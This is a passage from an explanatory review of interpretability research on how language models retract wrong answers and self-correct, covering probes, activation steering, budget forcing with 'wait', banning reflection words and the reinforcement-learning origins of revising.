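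In the table, recall is the share of wrong answers that the model retracted, and precision is the share of retracted answers that were wrong.

| Model | Recall, birthplace | Precision, birthplace | Recall, parent | Precision, parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 25.8% | 90.1% | 14.8% | 77.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.2% | 88.2% | 2.9% | 96.7% |
| Olmo2-7B | 13.2% | 98.8% | 1.5% | 88.2% |

All three models seldom retract an answer, but the answers they do retract are usually wrong. Precision on parent questions makes Qwen and Olmo look better than they are, because their question sets each contain 1,000 wrong answers and only 142 and 209 right ones, respectively. A larger model, Llama3.1-70B, retracted 53% of its wrong answers to birthplace questions, with a precision of 91%.

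The wording of the question also affects how often the model retracts wrong answers. Llama3.1-8B retracted 26% of its wrong answers when the question began "Name a", 46% when it began "Can you name", and only 6% when it ended with "Just name one." Precision was about 90% with all three wordings. Low recall therefore partly reflects how readily the model comments on its answer in a given setting, not only whether it can find the mistake.

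### A probe for belief

A model might fail to retract an answer that it could recognise as wrong because its hidden states represent the answer as right, or because they represent it as wrong without this affecting the text. To test these explanations, Yang and Jia trained probes to tell right answers from wrong ones on three other sets of short questions, using 800 examples from each. They then applied the probes to the hidden states just after the answers to the birthplace and parent questions.

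The probes were poor at separating right answers from wrong ones on these new questions. But from the middle layers onward, they were much better at predicting which answers the model would retract, even though their training data contained no retractions. Yang and Jia therefore call what the probe measures the model's *belief* about its answer at that moment, which can differ from the model's replies to verification questions. They conclude that models fail to retract wrong answers mainly because they treat them as right while writing. The pattern also held in Llama3.1-70B, although the probes predicted its retractions less well.

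Belief in this sense is different from uncertainty. The average uncertainty over an answer's tokens predicted retraction with an AUROC of 0.518, and disagreement among five sampled answers reached 0.533, both close to chance. Token probabilities were similarly uninformative in the trivia study of Gemma, although the researchers in that study asked for a verdict and here the model retracts unprompted.

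The probe's belief score must carry some information about correctness, because it predicts Llama3.1-8B's retractions, and about 90% of the answers to birthplace questions that the model retracts are wrong. But the score predicts correctness poorly overall, which suggests that this information is concentrated in a minority of answers with low scores, while most wrong answers score about as high as right ones.

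### Steering the belief

To test whether belief affects retraction, Yang and Jia changed it. For each layer, they took the average hidden state at the last token of the right answers in the probe's training data and subtracted the average for the wrong answers. This gave a vector v, which they added to or subtracted from the hidden state h at the last token of a new answer:

h′ = h ± αv

Adding the vector (*positive steering*) should make the model treat its answer as right, and subtracting it (*negative steering*) should make the model treat the answer as wrong. The number α sets the strength, and at α = 1 the change equals the average difference between a right and a wrong answer. For Llama3.1-8B, the researchers used α = 1.2 in each of nine layers, so the disturbance was large. They did not steer later tokens, to keep the rest of the text as natural as possible.

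The models retracted more than 70% of all their answers with negative steering and almost none with positive steering. Many of the retractions were fluent and specific. One steered model named Sterling K. Brown as a television actor born in Johannesburg, then said he wasn't from there and offered Sharlto Copley instead. The effect also held when the researchers reworded the questions or sampled the continuations at random.

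But negative steering doesn't make the models better at recognising their mistakes. The set of birthplace questions for Llama3.1-8B contains 601 wrong and 601 right answers, so the precision and recall give the number of right answers the model retracted. The table also gives the resulting sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c). For the second row, the researchers left the model unsteered and added "is" after its answer, so that it had to continue the sentence.

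| Condition | Wrong answers retracted | Right answers retracted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 25.8% | 2.8% | 1.26 | 1.28 |
| "is" added | 57.4% | 12.1% | 1.35 | 0.49 |
| Negative steering | 92.7% | 87.0% | 0.33 | −1.29 |
| Positive steering | 0.7% | 0% | – | – |

Negative steering makes the model retract nearly all its answers, whether right or wrong. This is expected if the vector directly sets the model's assessment of an answer, because strong enough steering overrides the original assessment. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that this kind of signal can cause retraction, but it does not provide a way to catch errors.

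In the first row, Llama3.1-8B separates its wrong answers from its right ones about as well as OLMo-3 does with "wait" after reinforcement learning (d′ of 1.29, criterion of 0.01), but it retracts far less readily. The tasks are too different for the close match in d′ to mean much, but the gap in the criterion suggests that a chat model and a reasoning model may differ more in how readily they revise than in how well they detect errors.

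### Two routes from belief to retraction

Belief affects retraction partly by changing how often the model continues after its answer. On the birthplace questions, Llama3.1-8B stopped immediately after its answer 74% of the time and so could not retract it. Negative steering reduced this to 0.2%, and positive steering raised it to 99%. When the model continues, it often adds details such as the person's birthplace, which may conflict with the question.

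Adding "is" after the answer prevents the model from stopping there, and this alone more than doubled the share of wrong answers it retracted. Because the added word comes after the answer, it cannot change the answer's hidden states or the belief that a probe measures from them. Many of the wrong answers that the model retracted in this condition must therefore have had the same belief score when the model did not retract them. This complicates the claim that a model fails to retract because it believes its answer, since the chance of a retraction depends on the opportunity to make one as well as on belief.

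However, models sometimes fail to retract wrong answers even when they keep writing after the answer. On the parent questions, adding "is" made no real difference to Llama3.1-8B's recall. Qwen2.5-7B stops after its answer to a birthplace question only 0.3% of the time, yet it retracts only 11% of its wrong answers. Steering still had a large effect on Llama3.1-8B even with "is" added. On birthplace questions, it retracted 57% of its wrong answers without steering, 97% with negative steering and 32% with positive steering.

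The other route is through attention, where each token contributes a *value vector*. The layer computes this vector from the token's hidden state and multiplies it by the attention weight. Steering could therefore make the model attend more to its answer, or it could change the value vectors of the answer's tokens. Yang and Jia separated these effects by copying either the weights or the value vectors from a steered run into an unsteered one.

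Negative steering increased attention to the answer by 0.03 to 0.04, where all the weights add up to 1. But copying the attention weights raised recall on the birthplace questions only from 57% to 59%, while copying the value vectors raised it to 98%, as much as full steering did. On the parent questions, copying the value vectors produced 56% recall, compared with 82% for full steering. The comparison between weights and value vectors is somewhat uneven, because the researchers copied weights in only 48 attention heads but value vectors in every layer. Even so, the results for all three models suggest that steering works mainly by changing the information stored at the answer's last token, which later tokens use. In Gemma, too, an evaluation of the answer was available at a token that later tokens could attend to.

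### Restarts while a model is being pushed off topic

Yang and Jia's steering changes how a model evaluates its answer, while in the other experiments, researchers use steering to change the answer itself and measure whether the model recovers. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability while adding a vector associated with human body positions to its hidden states. The model began to explain that the method depended on whether one was standing or sitting. With the steering still active, it then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sound explanation of probability, with a stray reference to Snell's law in optics.

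The researchers call this *endogenous steering resistance*. They measured it with 38 everyday questions, such as how to add fractions or fold a fitted sheet. The vectors came from sparse autoencoder latents unrelated to the question. For each latent, they set the strength so that the model's first attempt scored about 30 out of 100 on average. Another model split each response into attempts at each explicit restart and scored every attempt.

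With steering on, Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 responses, and about half of those restarts (3.8% of responses) led to a better answer. Four smaller models restarted in at most 1.2% of responses. Without steering, the models never restarted in 7,892 trials. This counts against the idea that restarting is purely a matter of style in these chat models, because a habit of restarting regardless of errors should sometimes show up in good answers. However, the unsteered answers scored 91 out of 100 on average and contained little to correct, so these trials provide little evidence about how the models handle ordinary mistakes.

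The 3.8% figure depends on the experimental settings. Weak steering does not push the model off topic, while strong steering makes it repeat itself or write nonsense, so restarts occur mainly in a narrow range between the two. The researchers chose the layer for steering partly because the restarts were clearer there. They counted only explicit restarts, not cases where the model drifted back to the question without comment. The effect does not depend on sparse autoencoders, since 3.6% of 278 responses included a successful restart when the steering vectors were made from random Wikipedia articles. Llama-3.3-70B also restarted far more often than the smaller models according to each of four other judging models.

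When instructed to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 31.7% of responses, up from 7.4% without the instruction. Successful restarts rose from 3.8% to 14.8% of responses, so the share of restarts that succeeded stayed at about half. Fine-tuning a smaller model on examples of self-correction had a similar effect, making restarts more frequent but no more likely to succeed.

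### Reading the off-topic text is enough

The word "resistance" suggests that the model detects the disturbance to its hidden states, as models sometimes can when researchers inject a concept and ask whether they notice anything. But the model could also detect from the text it has written that it isn't answering the question. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues took off-topic text that Llama-3.3-70B had written under steering and used the beginning of it as a prefill for the same model with the steering turned off. Only the text itself could now disturb the model's hidden states, so restarts should disappear if they require the model to detect the steering.

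| Condition | Responses | Restarted | Restarts that improved the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, 500 characters of off-topic text | 200 | 7.0% | about 95% |
| No steering, 1,100 characters | 192 | 13.5% | about 95% |
| No steering, 1,500 characters | 177 | 11.3% | about 95% |
| No steering, 2,000 characters | 109 | 11.9% | about 95% |
| Steering throughout, no prefill, same questions | not reported | 2–3% | about 50% |

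The model still restarted, so the off-topic text is enough to trigger restarts. These restarts also succeeded far more often than those under steering. McKenzie and colleagues infer that noticing the problem and recovering from it are separate, and that steering mainly interferes with recovery. A model that restarts while the vector is still active has to write its new answer under the same steering that pushed the first one off topic.

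The claim that the unsteered model restarts *more often* is less secure. The comparison rate of 2–3% is lower than the 7.4% in the main experiment because the prefills had to be long, which excluded questions on which the model had restarted before producing enough off-topic text. The researchers did not keep the detailed counts behind the 2–3%, and the 7.0% rate for the shortest prefill is no higher than the rate in the main experiment. These problems do not affect the conclusion that reading off-topic text is enough to trigger restarts, which needs only the contrast between about 73 restarts in 678 responses with off-topic text and none in 7,892 without it.

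This result shows that the model doesn't need a special ability to sense the steering, but it is compatible with internal error detection. The model has to process the off-topic text to find that it doesn't fit the question, and that processing may well produce a signal in its hidden states. The consistency heads that compare two numbers in a worked solution also detect errors inside the network, using evidence in the text.

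Even with the most effective prefill, however, the model continued without an explicit restart in more than 86% of responses. Like the models in the retraction study, Llama-3.3-70B almost never signals an error here when there is none, but it often fails to signal one when there is.

### Removing 26 latents

To find the parts of the network involved, McKenzie and colleagues also paired the model's normal answers with either the right question or a different one, and found 26 latents whose activity differed between the two. When they set these latents to zero during steered generation, the restart rate fell from 7.4% to 5.5%, and the rate of successful restarts fell from 3.8% to 2.8%. The quality of the first attempt hardly changed. Removing random latents with similar levels of activity did not reduce restarts, which occurred in 7.9% of responses.

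These latents contribute to restarts, but three quarters of the restarts still happen without them. The latents also don't form a simple detector of off-topic text. Some have fitting labels, such as hesitation or uncertainty, while others seem to concern formatting or technical definitions. About half showed no clear increase in activity on off-topic text, and some were more active when the answer matched the question.

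The researchers removed different groups of latents and tested the model on 20 new questions. The restart rate fell from 9.6% to 5.4% without the 18 latents that were more active on off-topic text, and to 4.6% without the other eight. Removing all 26 gave 5.9%. Each figure comes from about 240 responses, so the differences between the groups amount to only a few restarts. Still, the drop after removing the other eight suggests that restarts don't depend only on the 18.

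In 146 successful recoveries, the 26 latents were on average 4.4 times as active during the off-topic passage as in ordinary answers, and their activity began to fall before the restart. Latents with labels related to mistakes and apologies became more active as the restart approached and peaked shortly after it began. One would expect this order if detection led to the restart. However, the 26 latents would also be more active simply because the text was off topic, so timing alone doesn't establish a cause.

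### Staying on topic afterwards

Once the model has restarted, it often stays on topic even though the steering continues. Part of the reason may be that on-topic text makes more on-topic text likely. To measure this, McKenzie and colleagues took 447 episodes in which Llama-3.3-70B had restarted and compared the relevance of three kinds of continuation, all written under steering:

- With no earlier text to build on, the continuation scored 8.7.
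- After a clean on-topic passage as long as the model's own text following the restart, it scored 30.4.
- The text that the model had actually written after restarting scored 54.5.

The clean passage raises the score by about 22 points, and the natural recovery is about 46 points above the lowest score, so recent on-topic text accounts for roughly half of the improvement. The researchers suggest three explanations for the rest. Explicitly rejecting the distraction, with words such as "these methods are not real", may guide the model better than an ordinary on-topic passage does. Correcting may also engage other mechanisms, perhaps including the 26 latents. Or the model may use the steering as a clue to what it should avoid.

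Selection could also explain some of the remaining 24 points. The researchers' definition of endogenous steering resistance requires the later attempt to be better than the first. If all 447 episodes met this definition, the natural recoveries were in the sample because they had turned out well, while the new continuations in the other two conditions could turn out well or badly. A fairer test would cut each response just after the restart phrase, generate several new continuations under steering, and compare those with continuations of the clean passage.

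### Taking an answer back and getting it right

Yuan and colleagues measured only accuracy, while Yang and Jia recorded whether a model took its answer back. This difference may explain why Yang and Jia's steering results seem to contradict Yuan and colleagues' conclusion that error signals are diagnostic rather than causal.

The two groups also steered in nearly opposite directions. Yuan and colleagues used the formula h′ = h − α(h·ŵ)ŵ, where ŵ is the direction that their probe associates with errors. At α = 1, this removes the component of the hidden state along ŵ, and at higher values it reverses that component. When a hidden state indicates an error, the change makes it resemble one without an error, much like positive belief steering, which almost eliminated retraction. The experiment tested whether suppressing the error signal improved reasoning, but did not test the effect of strengthening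 it.

Yang and Jia tried negative steering on mathematics. They took 188 GSM8K problems that Llama3.1-8B had answered incorrectly and had GPT-4.1 mark the first incorrect token in each solution. They then applied negative steering to that token and the nine before it. In one problem, a download has to start over because the computer restarts 40% of the way through. The model had written that 60% of the file remained. After negative steering, it added that the download had to restart from the beginning and used the full file size.

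Negative steering led to the right answer in 37.8% of these cases, and positive steering in 17.6%. The unsteered model got them all wrong, so some of the improvement probably comes from disturbing a failed solution in any way. The gap of about 20 points is better evidence that doubt in particular helps. However, GPT-4.1 had already found the mistakes, and the researchers did not apply the same steering to correct solutions. Given how many right answers Llama3.1-8B retracted on the birthplace questions, steering without knowing where the errors are could easily do more harm than good.

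Other experiments also separate revising from getting the right answer. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, trained a very small model (3 million parameters) to combine six numbers to reach a target, writing BACK whenever it abandoned an attempt. By the end of the search, a probe could predict whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of about 0.94. Steering changed how often the model wrote BACK but never consistently improved its answers. In one of the better settings, it corrected five answers out of 256 and made three correct ones wrong.

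*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar separation in reasoning models. The researchers had three models rate their confidence each time they proposed an answer, and built a vector from the difference between high and low ratings. Subtracting this vector at the end of a proposed answer raised the probability that the next token was a word such as "Wait" or "But" by 36 to 42 percentage points, and adding it lowered the probability by 22 to 34 points. When the researchers steered continuously from a proposal partway through a solution, the models made about four fewer or five more later proposals, depending on the direction, with little change in accuracy.

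Cheng and colleagues' confidence vector seems to represent something broader than a tendency to write words like "not" and "but". They built another vector from whether the model continued or stopped after its answer. It changed backtracking about as much as the confidence vector, but it had little effect on stated confidence and pointed in an almost unrelated direction. This makes it more plausible that Yang and Jia's belief steering also does more than make such words more likely, but does not confirm it, because Cheng and colleagues studied different models.

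Steering cannot establish how much a model relies on such a signal when nobody interferes, as Cheng and colleagues point out. Their data from unsteered solutions are mixed. In two of the models, the hidden states lay further in the confident direction when the model was about to settle on its answer (correlations of 0.49 and 0.64), but the third showed no such relationship. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, report a clearer pattern in Qwen3-8B. They used conversations in which a model discovers a hidden rule by trial and error to build a vector that represents whether the current approach is working. Steering toward low values made the model backtrack in more of its solutions to competition problems. Without steering, the hidden states moved sharply toward low values just before the model began to backtrack.

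## How an internal signal becomes the word "wait"

For a reasoning model to write "wait", something in its hidden states has to raise that word's score above those of the other possible next words. "Wait" usually starts a sentence (Kou and colleagues found that it does so about 90% of the time in OLMo-3's base model), so it competes mainly with other openers such as "So" and "Therefore".

*Understanding Aha Moments* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared how models begin sentences when solving logic and number puzzles. Reasoning models often began with "Wait", "Hmm" or "Okay", while comparable chat models tended to use words like "First" and "Combining". Sentences in which the reasoning models reconsidered something also had lower average token probabilities, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of uncertainty. They may be right, but the lower probabilities could also arise because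 a sentence that opens with "wait" can continue in many directions, which would make each continuation less probable.

### A vector from the sentence before

Hidden states from before a revision are better evidence of its cause. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) examined them in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. DeepSeek made this model by training the base model Llama-3.1-8B on reasoning text from its larger R1 model. The researchers gave the model 300 prompts and used GPT-4o to mark the sentences in which the model backtracked. They then took the average hidden state shortly before backtracking and subtracted the average at comparable positions in all the text.

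The most effective vector came from layer 10 of 32, at the tokens 13 to 8 places before the backtracking began, which usually include the start of the previous sentence. Adding it during generation increased the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm" more than adding a vector from the backtracking tokens did. So part of what leads to a revision seems to be present about a sentence before the model writes "wait" or "hmm".

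The researchers next ran the same reasoning text through the base model and computed a second vector from its hidden states. The two vectors were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74. The base model's vector induced about as much backtracking in the reasoning model as the reasoning model's own vector did, but neither vector induced any in the base model.

A vector's effect depends on the layers after it. Both models seem to represent some property of the text that tends to precede backtracking, but only the reasoning model's later layers turn it into a revision. Training on reasoning text may have taught those layers to backtrack in response to a representation that already existed. Nobody knows what the property is. It could be uncertainty, a failed attempt, or simply that the model has just proposed an idea. It isn't just the word "wait", because the base model's vector does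 not directly raise the scores of "wait" or "but".

This direction is only part of what triggers backtracking. It is active through much of the model's reasoning, including where no backtracking follows, and the model sometimes backtracks when the direction is inactive. Adding the vector causes backtracking at moderate strengths but not at small ones, so Ward and colleagues suspect that several such signals combine.

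Counting words may also overstate the effect of strong steering. The researchers identified backtracking sentences by the word "wait". GPT-4o classified 63% of these sentences as backtracking in text generated without steering, but only 48% at the two highest steering strengths in this check. When the researchers read sentences themselves, they judged about 83% to be backtracking.

In one of Ward and colleagues' control conditions, random noise in the hidden states also made the model write "wait" noticeably more often, while its text seemed to stay coherent. They did not pursue this result, but it resembles the cases where models reported an injected concept without being able to name it. In both cases, the model may be responding to an unusual hidden state rather than to anything specific.

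### Latents that raise or lower the word

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, studied the same reasoning model without deciding in advance what to look for. They used a *crosscoder*, a kind of sparse autoencoder that breaks down the hidden states of two models together, and applied it to layer 15 of the reasoning model and its base model. For each of the crosscoder's 32,768 latents, they estimated how setting it to zero at the last token before "wait" would change the probability of that word. They kept the 50 latents that raised the probability most and the 50 that lowered it most.

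None of the latents that raise the probability of "wait" belonged to the base model alone. Latents specific to the reasoning model were more common among those that *lower* it, although the method for sorting them is imperfect. Training on reasoning text therefore seems to have taught the model when not to write "wait" as well as when to write it. For example, one latent that lowers the probability is active on the full stop that ends a stretch of reasoning, and another is active on the final answer to a maths problem.

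The researchers then steered with each latent on one problem, finding three primes that add up to 100. Without steering, the model wrote "Wait, but just to make sure" and checked whether it could do without the prime 2. Many of the raising latents made it repeat "wait" endlessly, so they probably act on the word itself. Other latents changed what the model did next, making it return to its first approach, recall irrelevant facts, or repeat that it didn't know. One latent made the model either conclude or look for another possibility, depending on the direction of steering.

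Three of the four latents the researchers chose as examples come from the group that lowers the probability of "wait". A latent can therefore make the word less likely at one point and still be involved in reconsidering.

The steering was very strong. At the highest setting, the added vector was one and a half times as long as the hidden state, and some of the resulting text was nonsense. Strengthening the raising latents even delayed the first "wait" slightly, which Troitskii and colleagues attribute to the steering being too strong.

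They also steered the model with these four latents on 100 problems from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model solved 81 of the 100 without steering. Steering during the first 100 tokens made the typical answer 21% to 45% longer. Accuracy stayed between 79% and 84% with the three lowering latents and fell to 61% with the raising one, so the longer answers were not clearly more accurate.

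### "But" before "wait"

The signals in these two studies come from the middle of the network or earlier, many layers before the final scores. Du, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior*, traced what happens in between with a method called the *logit lens*. A model normally turns only its last hidden state into token probabilities. The logit lens applies the same step to the hidden state at an earlier layer, which gives the words the model would favour if its computation stopped there.

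The researchers had two reasoning models solve 200 GSM8K problems and collected every point just before the model wrote "Wait", 535 in one model and 1,553 in the other. They also compared hidden states under prompts that asked for detailed or concise reasoning. They divided the layers into three groups:

| What the logit lens reads | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (28 layers) | Qwen3-4B-Thinking (36 layers) |
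|---|---|---|
| "Detailed" or "concise", from the difference between the two prompts | Layers 8–15 | Layers 11–22 |
| Turning-point words such as "but", and summing-up words such as "so" | Layers 16–21 | Layers 23–27 |
| "Wait" and similar words, rising until the model is likely to write them | Layers 22–27 | Layers 28–35 |

All of this happens while the model computes a single token, so it does not write "but" first and then "wait". In the second group of layers, "but" and "so" are already among the leading candidates for that token, while "wait" is still far down the list.

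Du and colleagues tested whether the early layers control the later ones by adding "Be detailed" or "Be concise" to the prompt, or by steering the first group of layers toward detail or conciseness. Pushing the model toward detail shifted probability from "so" words to "but" words in the second group of layers and raised the probability of "wait" and similar words in the third. Pushing it toward conciseness had the opposite effects. Steering had the same effects before "Hmm" and on medical questions.

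These interventions show that a preference for longer reasoning can make "wait" more likely even when the text is no more or less correct. In signal detection terms, they probably move the criterion. The experiment did not separate right steps from wrong ones, so it is unknown whether the interventions also change the model's sensitivity to errors.

The evidence that the three stages form a causal chain is weaker. Steering the early layers could affect "but" and "wait" independently. To rule this out, the researchers would have to hold the "but" signal fixed while steering and check whether "wait" still became more likely. The word lists also overlap, since "Wait" is on the list of turning-point words and "But" is on the list of reflection words. The researchers found that this overlap accounts for much of the turning-point signal in the late layers.

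A more basic gap is that they traced the layers only at points where "Wait" came next. The middle layers might show "but" and "so" at the start of almost any sentence, whatever its first word. Comparing these points with the starts of sentences that opened differently would show which part of the pattern is specific to revision.

The logit lens can reveal only information that already points toward particular words. It would barely detect Ward and colleagues' layer-10 vector, which induces backtracking without favouring "wait" or "but". Later layers may also not use a word that the lens detects, or may cancel it.

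### Reflective states in pretrained models

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, also argue that reasoning models build on something their base models already have. They found reflection words such as "wait" or "reconsider" in only 0.6% of the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B's answers to MATH-500. They then gave it the start of solutions written by a reasoning model trained from it, cut off just before the word "wait". The base model then produced a reflection word 18.6% of the time.

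The researchers see this as a hidden capacity for reflection. But the borrowed openings were also in the reasoning model's chatty style ("Okay, so I need to…"), in which "wait" is a natural next word, so a model that merely continued the style would write it more often too. Comparing openings that contained an error with equally chatty ones that did not would better separate the two explanations.

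Zhu and colleagues also compared hidden states just before "wait" with those at the same kind of token, such as a full stop, where no reflection followed within 100 tokens. In both models, the two groups form separate clusters in a two-dimensional plot of a middle layer. But some separation is expected, because the model uses the hidden state before a word to predict that word.

From the difference between the two averages, they made a vector v and changed the hidden state h as follows:

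h′ = h + αv⟨h, v⟩

The term ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far the hidden state already lies along v. A positive α therefore amplifies any reflective signal already present, and a negative α weakens it, instead of adding the same amount everywhere. The table gives their results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, including a condition in which they appended "wait" to short answers. AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students, has 30 problems.

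| Condition | MATH-500 accuracy | Average tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 92.7% | 3,585 | 55.8% | 4,558 |
| Reflection steered up | 93.5% | 8,959 | 58.2% | 5,684 |
| Reflection steered down | 91.2% | 2,439 | 52.9% | 3,319 |
| "Wait" appended | 93.1% | 7,111 | 54.5% | 9,629 |

On MATH-500, steering the model toward more reflection made its answers two and a half times as long but raised accuracy by less than one point. Steering it toward less reflection reduced token use by about a third and lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. Most, but not quite all, of the reflection on these problems was evidently unnecessary.

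The gains were larger in models without reasoning training. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 44.8% to 56.8%, and the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 44.0% to 57.7%. Their answers became roughly twice as long, so steering may have just made the models write out more of their working. Zhu and colleagues don't report how often these steered models reflected, so the gains don't necessarily contradict Ward and colleagues, whose vectors induced no backtracking in a base model.

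This kind of steering is fairly selective but not precise. In *ReflCtrl* (2025), strong steering against reflection in two distilled reasoning models removed 75% to 85% of the tokens in reflective steps, but also 34% to 44% of all other reasoning tokens.

### Writing the word for the model

Once "wait" is in the text, it influences later tokens regardless of why it is there, so researchers can study its effect by inserting it themselves. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) popularized this technique as *budget forcing*. They fine-tuned the chat model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions paired with reasoning from a Google model. When the resulting model was about to end its reasoning, their program blocked the end-of-reasoning token and appended "Wait" instead.

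In their example, the model counts the letter r in "raspberry", gets 2 and tries to stop. After the program adds "Wait", the model rereads the question, counts again and gets 3. It then explains that its first answer came from "a quick reading of the word". Nothing in the text suggests that it doubted the 2 before the program intervened, so here the added "Wait" led the model to find its error.

This is possible because the probability of "wait" given the text so far, which an error may raise, is separate from the probability of a re-check once "wait" has appeared. In the text that reasoning models learn from, a re-check usually follows the word, so the second probability is high even if nothing was wrong. Budget forcing sets the first probability to 1 and leaves the second unchanged.

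A model can produce "wait" by chance, without an experimenter's intervention. Suppose "wait" has a 3% chance of opening each sentence, even when the reasoning is sound. In a solution of 100 sentences, the chance that it opens at least one is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. The model then re-checks its work because of a random draw. If the re-check finds an error, a reader would naturally assume that the model had noticed the error before writing "wait".

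A model can re-check a step without changing it. Kou and colleagues took correct steps that a model had originally continued without revising, and inserted either "Wait," or "Next," after them. In OLMo-3's base model, which already writes "wait" often, they found that "Wait," had no effect, compared with "Next,", on whether the following three sentences revised the step.

Budget forcing improved accuracy modestly in the original study, from 50.0% to 56.7% on AIME 2024, from 56.6% to 59.6% on the science questions of GPQA-D, and from 92.6% to 93.0% on MATH-500. The AIME gain is two more problems out of 30. The improvement levelled off by the sixth "Wait", and Muennighoff and colleagues warn that blocking the end of the reasoning too often can make the model repeat itself in a loop.

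Later results are less encouraging. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that appending "Wait" could raise accuracy, lower it or leave it unchanged. On most problems, the models kept their answer and often repeated earlier text. On others, they switched back and forth between answers. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, appending "Wait" more than doubled the length of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers on MATH-500 and lowered its accuracy from 44.0% to 40.1%, but it raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on GPQA-D from 27.1% to 32.0%.

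Newer training methods can also weaken the effect. *Budget Internalization* (2026) describes a version of Qwen3.5-4B trained to reason within a limit of about 4,000 tokens. The researchers discarded the model's final answer, appended "Wait" and let it continue. The model used more tokens, but the extra reasoning did not bring the usual improvement in accuracy.

### Banning the word

*Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) found that two distilled reasoning models were less accurate on AIME problems when their answers contained more reflection markers. This correlation does not show that the markers cause errors, because difficult problems lead to both more reflection and more failures. Banning the words tests this more directly.

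In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) banned 17 words, including "wait", "hmm", "but", "however" and "check", by lowering their scores so far that a model would almost never pick them. For three sets of competition problems, of which AMC is the easiest, the table shows accuracy before and after the ban and how much shorter the answers became.

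| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3% → 95.5%, 30% shorter | 73.3% → 71.3%, 16% shorter | 66.7% → 68.0%, 31% shorter |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0% → 96.0%, 28% shorter | 70.0% → 69.3%, 26% shorter | 59.3% → 62.7%, 23% shorter |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% → 96.7%, 13% shorter | 81.3% → 83.3%, 16% shorter | 66.7% → 64.4%, 14% shorter |

Accuracy rose in five of the nine comparisons and fell in four, mostly by small amounts. On AIME, with 30 problems and five runs, a difference of two percentage points is three answers out of 150. The scoring also somewhat favours the ban, because an answer counted as wrong if it reached 32,768 tokens before the reasoning was complete. Shorter reasoning can therefore raise accuracy by finishing within the limit, even if it is no better.

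The ban hurts some models more. Three smaller Qwen3 models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, lost more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues point out that these models learned to reason by imitating the output of other models, whereas Qwen3-32B was trained with reinforcement learning. They suggest that imitation makes a model depend on the words that structure its reasoning. If so, "wait" would work in these models as a cue that starts a learned routine. But these models are also smaller, so size could also explain the difference. On one set of image questions, the ban lowered the score of the reasoning model Kimi-VL by about 7 points and shortened its answers by 60%.

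The length limit matters even more in the tests by Yu and colleagues, who banned a broader list of words and stopped every answer at 4,096 tokens. With no words banned, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 21.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 55.8% in Zhu and colleagues' tests, which allowed about eight times as many tokens. The limit probably cut many answers short, which would favor any intervention that makes answers shorter.

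In the control conditions, however, banning ordinary words such as "large", "total" and "value" generally lowered accuracy more than banning the markers did. On AIME 2024, the same model scored 23.4% without the markers and 20.1% without a random set of ordinary words.

Telling a model in the prompt to avoid the words was less reliable and sometimes made "wait" more frequent. Even under the strict ban, almost all of the larger model's reflective answers on GSM8K stayed reflective, according to a GPT model that classified them. In one answer, the model wrote "There must be a mistake in my understanding", reread the problem and corrected its result.

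## Where the habit of revising comes from

The best-known explanation for the habit of revising is reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made by applying reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters. The training rewarded correct final answers and the required formatting, but not checking or correcting. Even so, the model reconsidered its work more often as training went on.

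For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and an algorithm called GRPO compared their rewards. An answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 4 of the 16 answers are right. The mean is then 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in an answer is assigned that answer's advantage, so training makes the tokens in right answers more likely and those in wrong answers less likely. A "wait" in a right answer therefore becomes more likely even if the re-check changed nothing. Training does not directly raise the probability of a word that appears in none of the answers.

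Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Partway through solving √(a − √(a + x)) = x, an intermediate version of the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then went back to the original equation and squared both sides again. DeepSeek also counted ten words associated with reflection, including "wait", "mistake" and "check", and found that they appeared five to seven times as often as at the start of training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

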